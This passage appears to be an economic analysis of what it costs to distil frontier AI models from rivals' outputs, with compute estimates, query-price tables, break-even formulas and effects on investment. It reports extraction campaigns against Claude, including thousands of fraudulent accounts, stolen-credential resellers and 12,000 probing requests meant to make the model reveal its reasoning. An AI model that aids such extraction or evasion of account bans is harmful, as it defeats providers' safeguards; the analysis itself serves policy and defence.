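The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for a different reason, saying it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If DeepSeek trained V3 on answers from other companies' models, what it paid for them belongs in the total, but the amount was probably small. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $10,000, and DeepSeek would have had to buy about 560 billion to double the $5.6 million. The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent on building models that could give such answers. That sum is far larger, but it is an expense DeepSeek avoided. Leaving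 out research and salaries almost certainly understates V3's cost by more than leaving out the data does.

### What frontier developers spend

Frontier companies rarely publish their GPU-hours, so outsiders estimate them from the amount of computation. Wani and colleagues start from an outside estimate that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They convert this to 27.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processor, which would cost about $56 million at $2 an hour, ten times the figure for V3.

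Epoch AI estimates the same ratio between two reasoning models, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and ten times as many for OpenAI's o1, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, also suggests that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train. Harrigan's percentage is therefore close to these estimates for training runs, but they don't show that a Chinese company's whole budget is a tenth of an American one's.

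Company accounts give a rough idea of the whole budget. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. Much of that pays for answering customers' requests rather than developing models. Even if only a tenth went to development, that would be almost $1.8 billion a quarter, over 30 times the estimate for GPT-4o's final training run.

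### A 2,000-fold saving

Wani and colleagues report that making a distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes 622 GPU-hours, while training an ordinary model of the same size takes 1.26 million. They conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient. Their method is to count operations:

ordinary training = 6 × *N* × *D*

distillation = 2 × *N*ₜ × *D* + 6 × *N*ₛ × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters in a model and *D* is the number of tokens. The distillation formula adds the compute needed to run the teacher, which has *N*ₜ parameters, to the compute needed to train the student, which has *N*ₛ. The ordinary model is Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. The distilled model was trained on about 600 million tokens generated by an updated version of R1.

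However, the distilled model is also Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek took Alibaba's finished model and trained it a little more, so producing the distilled model also took those 1.26 million hours, plus the time spent training its teacher.

| Work included | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the traces and training the student on them | 622 |
| The same, plus training Qwen3-8B | 1.26 million |
| The same, plus training Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 | 4.05 million |

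Even the largest total leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced R1 and all the experiments at both companies. It also combines hours from two slightly different processors, so it is approximate.

The 622 hours are a fair estimate of the computing time the last step takes for somebody who already has both models, partly because two errors happen to offset each other. Wani and colleagues assumed 750 tokens per training example, while Epoch AI gives about 5,000, which would raise the total to about 4,100 hours. They also counted all of the teacher's 685 billion parameters, although R1 uses only 37 billion for any one token. Correcting both errors gives about 360 hours. In practice the figure would be higher, because processors work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains.

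A fairer comparison is with fine-tuning, another way of improving a finished model. By the same method, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 10 billion tokens of specialist text takes 1,053 hours. Distillation and fine-tuning therefore take about the same number of hours.

NetEase Youdao's school mathematics model, which cost $26,000 to train, is a similar case. Wu and colleagues started from a model distilled from R1 and trained on about 540,000 problems, 330,000 of them from the company's own education business. The company's staff had corrected the data by hand. A newcomer with $26,000 would have to find those problems elsewhere.

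### The Apertus accounts

The Apertus project provides more complete figures because it made both the teacher and the students. The table gives the figures from Panferov and colleagues as shares of the computation used to pretrain the teacher.

| Stage | Share of the teacher's pretraining |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter teacher | 100% |
| Running the teacher over 1.7 trillion tokens | 3.8% |
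| Training the 0.5-billion-parameter student | 0.5% |
| Training the 1.5-billion-parameter student | 2.2% |
| Training the 4-billion-parameter student | 5.4% |

Using the same teacher output to train all three students saved a lot. If only the smallest student had been trained, running the teacher would have accounted for almost nine-tenths of the cost.

Distillation saved computation only if the teacher's pretraining is left out. SmolLM3-3B, an ordinarily trained model, is close to the largest student in size and in average test score (60.9 against 61.5). Making the largest student took about a third as much computation as making SmolLM3-3B, or four times as much with the teacher's pretraining included. The project's team wanted the teacher anyway, so the smaller figure is the right one for judging their decision to make students. It is also the right one for a copier, who uses a teacher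 that somebody else has already trained.

These accounts still leave out staff, experiments and data. The student models were trained on the most carefully filtered part of the teacher's training text, which the project had already prepared.

### What a copier pays for

The cost of copying a model includes queries, access, data cleaning, a base model, further training and staff. For a small student model, queries cost far more than training. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its student models would cost $100,000 at $25 per million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes about 140 GPU-hours, which costs about $280.

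Access costs extra if the provider doesn't want the copier as a customer. Anthropic linked 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the requests that Moonshot relayed from its customers. Alibaba had two pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Someone has to create such accounts, pay for them and keep spares. Copiers also use queries to find out what works. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning, and most failed. If each produced 2,000 tokens, the test would have cost about $600 at list price.

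Cleaning traces with Claude, as Zhipu did, can double the query bill, because rewriting a trace at the same length uses as many output tokens as generating it. But Moonshot and DeepSeek collected some of their data by passing on their own customers' requests, so those customers' payments may have covered part of the cost.

Anyone can download a base model for free, but a laboratory that wants to compete near the frontier will usually pretrain its own, which costs millions of dollars even by DeepSeek's narrow accounting. It must then pay for reinforcement learning and researchers. A hundred researchers paid at DeepSeek's rates could easily cost more than the queries to the model being copied.

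### The price of 151 million exchanges

Anthropic hasn't published how many tokens Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained or what Alibaba paid for them, so any price depends on assumptions. Suppose each answer had 2,000 tokens, including any reasoning, and cost $25 per million:

151,000,000 × 2,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $7.55 million

With 10,000 tokens per answer, the total is about $38 million. The price is realistic, since Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Alibaba targeted the slightly older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Prices vary a lot between models, as Anthropic's *Pricing* page shows.

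| Model | Output price per million tokens | 2,000 tokens per answer | 10,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $75 | $22.7 million | $113 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $7.6 million | $38 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $6.0 million | $30 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $12.1 million | $60 million |

Opus 5.5 is the current successor to the models that Alibaba used, and Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at $50. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, puts the price of Fable 5.2 at 20 per cent below that of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who send requests in batches and can wait for the answers, which would suit someone copying a model with a long list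 of prepared questions.

Providers also charge for input, the text a customer sends. This hardly matters for a single question, but it does for agents, which resend the conversation at every step. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page reports that the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens on a set of benchmarks, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

Caching keeps that from making Alibaba's queries extremely expensive, because the provider stores the earlier part of a conversation and charges much less to read it again. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for new input, $5 to process input and store it for five minutes, and $0.20 to read it back. Agents can get most of their input at the lowest price. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), agents used 75.1 billion tokens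 from DeepSeek's models, and fewer than 2 per cent were uncached.

The next table shows the cost of all 151 million exchanges at Opus 5.5's prices, with 2,000 output tokens each. The caching row assumes that 98 per cent of the input comes from the cache and that the copier pays the $5 rate for the rest.

| Type of request | Input tokens per exchange | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
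| Single questions | 500 | $0.3 million | $6.0 million | $6.3 million |
| Agent steps with caching | 200,000 | $8.9 million | $6.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Agent steps without caching | 200,000 | $120.8 million | $6.0 million | $126.8 million |

Alibaba's requests were probably a mixture, and 200,000 tokens is a high average even for long programming tasks. A copier who moved a conversation between accounts would probably lose the cache and pay full price for the input, so a copier using thousands of accounts would do best to keep each task on one account.

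Few copiers pay list price. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The monthly fee is fixed, so the price per token falls as use rises. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows use that would cost $2,000 at list price. The agent steps that cost $15 million at list price would then take 7,500 subscriptions for one month each, at a total cost of $1.5 million. Spread over three months, they would need 2,500 accounts at a time, fewer than the 3,500 that Alibaba used at its peak.

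The cheapest resellers offer about the same discount. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, they rely partly on stolen credentials, in which case the victim or Anthropic pays for the usage. The effective discount is smaller if the reseller substitutes a cheaper model. If three in ten answers came from that model, each genuine Claude answer would cost the buyer 43 per cent more, and the buyer would still have to identify the substituted answers.

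So Alibaba may have paid anywhere from under $1 million to more than $100 million, but a total in the low millions to low tens of millions seems most likely. Even $15 million is only about a quarter of the estimated cost of GPT-4o's final training run, and a careful copier would need to spend much less. Epoch AI thinks 100 billion output tokens could noticeably improve a model's post-training, and at Opus 5.5's price they would cost $2 million.

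### Copying or waiting

A laboratory that can't afford to match a frontier model today can also wait until doing so is cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer who waits a year can reach the same ability with about a sixth of the computation. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to get a given benchmark score was falling faster, about 13-fold a year. Because that figure doesn't cover training, the sixfold estimate is the better guide to training costs.

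DeepSeek's V3 is an example of how quickly training costs can fall. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Meta also had better processors. This is a single pair of models, and Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token, so an elevenfold fall in five months is not typical.

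If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, a training run that costs *C* today will cost *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. With *r* = 6, the cost of a $60 million run would fall as follows:

| Wait | Cost of reaching the same ability |
|---|---|
| None | $60 million |
| 3 months | $38 million |
| 6 months | $24 million |
| 1 year | $10 million |
| 2 years | $1.7 million |

The same formula converts a saving from distillation into time. If training on a rival's answers cuts the cost by a factor of *k*, waiting ln *k* / ln *r* years achieves the same reduction. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces computation several-fold. With *r* = 6, a threefold saving is equivalent to waiting ln 3 / ln 6 = 0.61 years, a little over seven months.

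The copier also has to pay for the teacher's answers, which reduces the time that copying saves. Suppose distillation cuts the cost of the $60 million run to $20 million, and the answers cost $15 million. The total is $35 million. The run would cost that much without a teacher 3.6 months later, so copying saves 3.6 months. If the same answers cost $1.5 million, copying saves about seven months.

Waiting works only if somebody keeps finding better methods and the laboratory learns about them. Methods often spread without distillation. Epoch AI notes that several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outlines of the design. But a laboratory that learns of a new method still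 has to run its own experiments and train a new model, which might take three months, and the leading models improve in the meantime.

Copying and waiting also overlap more than the formula implies. Prices fall partly because developers distill their own models, so a customer who waits a year for a cheaper model may be waiting for the developer's distilled copy. Waiting also lowers the price of a teacher's answers. Opus 5.5 is better than Opus 4.1 and costs $20 per million output tokens instead of $75, so a copier who waits can buy better answers for about a quarter of the price.

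## When does copying stop paying, and what does it do to investment?

A company that wants a better model can train on a rival's answers or develop the same ability itself. Copying is cheaper as long as

*E* + *S* < *I* + *V*

Here *E* is the extraction cost, and *S* is the cost of building and training the student. *I* is the cost of developing an equally good model independently, and *V* is the value of having it sooner. The extraction cost depends on how many usable examples the copier needs, *N*, and on what each one costs:

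*E* = *N* × *c* / (*a* × *q*)

The price of one request is *c*, the share of requests that the provider doesn't block is *a*, and the share of answers received that are useful for training is *q*. If half the requests get through and 40 per cent of those answers are useful, the copier needs five requests for each useful example.

Suppose independent development costs $60 million, the student costs $20 million, and finishing early brings in another $20 million of sales. Copying then pays if the answers cost less than $60 million. A 2,000-token answer at $25 per million tokens costs 5 cents, so the copier would break even at 1.2 billion answers if all were usable.

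### What a defence adds to the price

In October, Anthropic reported that the number of reasoning tokens copiers were extracting had fallen 10- to 100-fold. The table shows what happens if only 10 per cent or 1 per cent of requests produce a usable example. The figures are based on assumed lengths of 2,000 tokens per answer and 5,000 per reasoning trace.

| Share of requests that work | Usable examples from 151 million requests | Cost of 151 million usable answers | Cost of 800,000 usable traces |
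|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 151 million | $7.6 million | $0.1 million |
| 10% | 15.1 million | $76 million | $1 million |
| 1% | 1.5 million | $755 million | $10 million |

Nobody would pay $755 million to collect as much data as Alibaba did, but a copier who sent as many requests would still get 1.5 million usable examples. That is ten times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, and nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

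Setting the two sides of the rule equal gives the share of requests that has to work for copying to break even:

*a* × *q* = *N* × *c* / (*I* + *V* − *S*)

For copying to pay, a copier who needs 151 million answers, as Alibaba did, must get about one request in eight past the defence. A copier who needs only 800,000 traces, as DeepSeek's students did, must get one in 600 through. A defence that lets 1 per cent through would therefore stop the first copier but not the second.

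The formula assumes that the copier pays for blocked requests. Anthropic now charges for many of them. Where a provider doesn't, blocking makes the copier lose accounts and time instead of money.

### Data, accounts and time

Student models improve quickly with their first examples and slowly after that. On AIME, the student that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored only about nine points higher than one of the same size trained on 17,000. Buying the other 783,000 traces would cost about $98,000 if every request worked and $9.8 million if only 1 per cent did. At the higher price, a copier might reasonably stop at 17,000, which would cost only about $210,000. The defence would then lower the student's score by about nine points but leave it with most of the improvement.

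A copier can run out of accounts before it runs out of money. Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. At that rate, if 1 per cent of requests produce a usable example, an account that lasts 90 days produces about 770, and collecting 1.5 million takes about 1,900 accounts. If the provider bans every account after two hours, each produces less than one example on average, and the copier needs about 2 million accounts. The requests cost $7.5 million in both cases. So far, Anthropic has banned only some accounts that quickly.

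A copier with too few accounts has to spread its requests over a longer period. At a tenth of Alibaba's peak rate, 150 million requests would take 500 days. Meanwhile, the teacher model goes out of date and independent development gets cheaper, so slow copying can become unprofitable before it is finished.

Copiers also need good questions to put to the model they are copying. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi let developers use its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period so that it could use their sessions to distil Claude. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. If so, the cost of copying Claude included running the free trial as well as buying Claude's answers.

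*Distilling The Moat* (2026), a blog essay on the business of AI companies, argues that a copier needs fewer exchanges the closer its model already is to the teacher. It compares DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with MiniMax's 13 million. This is plausible, because a better model has less to learn. But the two figures are only Anthropic's counts of the exchanges, and either company may have taken more or fewer than it needed.

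Defences that raise the price mainly affect copiers with small budgets. In the table, a start-up with $500,000 could buy 800,000 traces if every request worked, but not if only one in ten did. Alibaba could buy them even if only one in 100 did. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that higher costs deter untrustworthy actors for whom a dangerous AI capability was barely worth having, and give defenders limited time to prepare other defences.

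A legal penalty would add a cost that doesn't depend on the number of examples. Just Security describes copying as currently having a high expected benefit and "near-zero expected cost". If a company believed that copying carried a one-in-ten chance of losing $500 million through sanctions, it should add $50 million to the cost of copying, which is five times the highest price in the table for 800,000 traces.

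### Expensive answers and cheap students

Some of a model's ability comes from the computation it does while answering, such as writing a very long trace or trying a problem many times and keeping the best result. This makes each example more expensive to buy. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens and costs 50 cents. A correct solution then costs $10 on average, 200 times as much as a short answer. The copier pays for the 19 failures too, but trains the student only on the success. Afterwards the student may solve similar problems in far fewer attempts.

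In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) measured how much cheaper a student can be to run. They recorded two OpenAI models, the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, attempting the same 99 spreadsheet tasks. Another model compared the recordings and wrote a document of advice, which Luna read before each new task. Luna's weights stayed the same, so this is distillation only in a loose sense. On 200 other tasks, Luna's score rose from 25.3 to 69.7 per cent with the advice, compared with 78.5 per cent for Terra. Running Luna this way cost 0.35 cents per task, about an eighth as much as Terra.

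Comparing the recordings and writing the advice document cost $3.28. Making the recordings would add about $3 at the same prices. Since Luna saves about 2.5 cents per task, both would pay for themselves after roughly 250 tasks. Yuan and colleagues had removed Terra's reasoning, so the model that wrote the document received only a record of Terra's actions. Hiding reasoning traces therefore does little to protect this kind of knowledge.

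The method probably worked better in this experiment than it would elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues had given Terra written advice to make it a stronger teacher. Much of the gap between the two models was therefore knowledge that fits in a document. They acknowledge that a document cannot supply abilities the student lacks, such as deeper calculation.

They also tested ordinary fine-tuning by training an open Qwen model on recorded outputs from a DeepSeek teacher, including its reasoning. Qwen's score rose from 28.0 to 55.5 per cent after one pass through the recordings, then levelled off over four more passes, with scores between 61.5 and 72.3. A copier with few examples can therefore benefit from reusing them, but only up to a point.

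A copier who saves money on development by training a small student may have to spend some of it again whenever a customer asks a hard question. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student beat a single attempt by R1 on AIME, but only by making 64 attempts at each problem, and R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. If the two models' answers are equally long, the student's 64 attempts take about 12 times as much computation as one attempt by R1. The 32-billion-parameter student does well in one attempt, but it uses almost as many parameters per token as R1.

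### Lead time, prices and restricted release

A developer can tolerate copying if its model earns enough before the copy arrives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly models lose business on OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching models takes almost no work. A leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from rival developers take about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third. Price competition accounts for almost none of the loss.

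They estimate that the share falls by about 7 per cent a week. From this we can roughly calculate how much of a model's lifetime revenue its developer has earned by the time a copy appears. The last column assumes that the market grows about 4.5-fold a year, as Anthropic's revenue has.

| Copy appears after | Revenue already earned, constant market | Revenue already earned, growing market |
|---|---|---|
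| 5 weeks | 30% | 19% |
| 3 months | 60% | 41% |
| 6 months | 84% | 66% |
| 1 year | 97% | 88% |

A developer earns most of the revenue before the copy appears if its lead is six months, but not if it is five weeks, roughly the time between Fable 5 and Kimi K3. A copy wouldn't take all the remaining revenue, but some of the rivals behind the measured decline may have been trained on output from Claude or GPT.

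OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily. Large companies with contracts and tested software move more slowly, which gives a developer more time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a customer that gets better at adapting one developer's AI with experience. This experience keeps the customer loyal unless it is just as useful with a competitor's AI. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, similarly emphasises specialised infrastructure and capabilities that an established company can withhold and that a newcomer needs but cannot get by copying a model's answers.

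Raising prices is a poor defence. *Distilling The Moat* argues that distillation works so well because developers sell their models' answers at a heavy loss, and that it would be unaffordable if they made large profits. But a copier who needs little data could still afford it. A tenfold price rise would increase the cost of 800,000 traces from $100,000 to $1 million, and every other customer would also pay ten times as much. The essay concedes that higher prices would drive away customers and that copiers could still use free accounts.

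Flat subscriptions make prices even less of a deterrent to copying, because an extra request costs nothing until the subscriber reaches the usage limit. A developer can lower the limit or charge for heavy use, but either change also affects programmers who run agents all day.

Keeping the best model off the market seems to protect it better. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is publicly available. But a model sold to only a few customers earns less, and competitors keep improving. If a model loses half its share in its first 12 weeks, one that goes on sale 12 weeks late will probably start with about half the share it could have had. The developer can still use the model for its own research, and Epoch AI expects this to become a bigger advantage in the next few years.

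The research behind a model can spread even when access to the model is restricted. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough and the others, now knowing it is possible, all start working on it. According to Epoch AI, research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. A follower that avoids dead ends can therefore save a lot of money without ever querying the leader's model.

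### Imitation and the incentive to innovate

Economists have argued since at least the 1960s that a company has little reason to develop something new if rivals can imitate it for much less. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first attempt to measure this, a 1981 study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost 65 per cent as much as the original development and took 70 per cent as long. Companies still introduced new products, mostly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

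Copying a language model isn't necessarily cheaper than that. In the example above, the student costs $20 million and 151 million answers cost $7.6 million, for a total of 46 per cent of the $60 million cost of independent development. The ratio was between 40 and 90 per cent for about half of Mansfield's products. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. AI companies have such know-how too, but their rivals catch up in months.

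Bessen and Maskin (2000), in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation*, show that imitation can either prevent research or encourage it. In their basic model, a company invests despite imitation only if

*s* × *p* × *v* > *k*

where *k* is the cost of the research, *p* is its chance of success, *v* is the value of the innovation, and *s* is the share of that value the innovator keeps when a rival copies it for free. Suppose the research costs $30 million and has a 50 per cent chance of producing something worth $100 million. Without imitation, the expected profit is $20 million. If a copier leaves the innovator with 45 per cent of the value, it expects to lose $7.5 million, so it doesn't invest and there is nothing to copy.

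Now suppose each innovation is worth $200 million and makes another one possible. If there were only one innovation, the rival would do best to wait and copy it. In a sequence, the rival also wants there to be a next innovation, so it does its own research as well as copying. With both companies working independently, the chance of each innovation succeeding rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Over the whole sequence, the first company can expect a profit of $150 million, compared with $140 million if it had worked alone with complete protection from copying. The total benefit to society rises from $140 million to $360 million.

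A slightly smaller share of the value would erase the first company's gain. If it kept 40 per cent instead of 45, its expected profit would be $120 million and it would prefer protection, although society would still be better off with two companies.

This argument depends on the copier doing useful research of its own. DeepSeek does, and Epoch AI points out that larger companies can adopt methods that smaller ones develop, especially when the models are open. A reseller that passes on Claude's answers under another name contributes nothing to later research.

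### Has copying reduced investment?

Just Security argues that copying undermines the business of frontier developers, because it is harder to earn back the cost of training if a copier gives away similar abilities. After the release of Kimi K3, Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that open-weight models deter laboratories from investing, according to an article quoted in the comments on *Distilling The Moat*.

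Developers have to earn their money quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60 per cent profit margin, a model that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train must be selling at a rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch to repay its training run. Losing some of those sales to a copy could turn a profit into a loss. But a developer also carries data, methods and base models over to its next release. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lead based on these shrinks by 39 to 50 per cent a year, far more slowly than a single model's share. If copying doubled the speed at which rivals caught up, that lead would be worth only about half as much. Over the long run, this could hurt developers more than losing sales of any one model.

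Spending has kept growing so far. In early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm about cheap competition, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $325 billion for the year. They ended up spending about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. Cheap competition didn't make investors give up. However, most of this money buys data centres, which also serve customers, and nobody knows how much the companies would have spent without copying.

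Competition can also force developers to spend more. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that laboratories have to put all their profits into the next training run, because competitors catch up with any laboratory that slows down. Copying shortens a laboratory's lead and so adds to this pressure, as long as investors are willing to fund the spending.

Whether developers invest enough is a separate question. When a developer improves its model, some of its extra profit comes from taking customers from rivals, which doesn't benefit society as a whole. Customers also get benefits they don't pay for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is worth about 74 per cent of these unpaid benefits, so developers invest too little from society's point of view. If open-weight models came closer to the frontier, the figure would fall to 51 per cent, and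 developers would capture even less of the value they create. This supports the worry about copying, though the calculation holds rivals' behaviour fixed and uses data from one marketplace.

Customers have gained a great deal from competition. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, almost entirely because new models arrive. According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, some businesses will probably find cheaper models good enough for most of their needs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some American companies have already moved work to Chinese models to save money. But it finds that Kimi K3 had no clear cost advantage over other frontier models after accounting for token use and speed. American developers also make cheap models by distilling their own, so unauthorised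 copying can explain only part of the fall in prices.

Based on the history of open-source software, the same study predicts that free models will shift profits between companies more than they reduce them. Profits would move to companies that control distribution, infrastructure or the relationship with customers. A cloud company can charge for running a copied model as easily as for running the original, but a developer that mainly sells its own model loses any customer who switches to the copy. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* reports that more than 60 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned the government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI. Anthropic, by contrast, has campaigned for action against distillation. The different effects of copying on these companies' profits may partly explain the disagreement.
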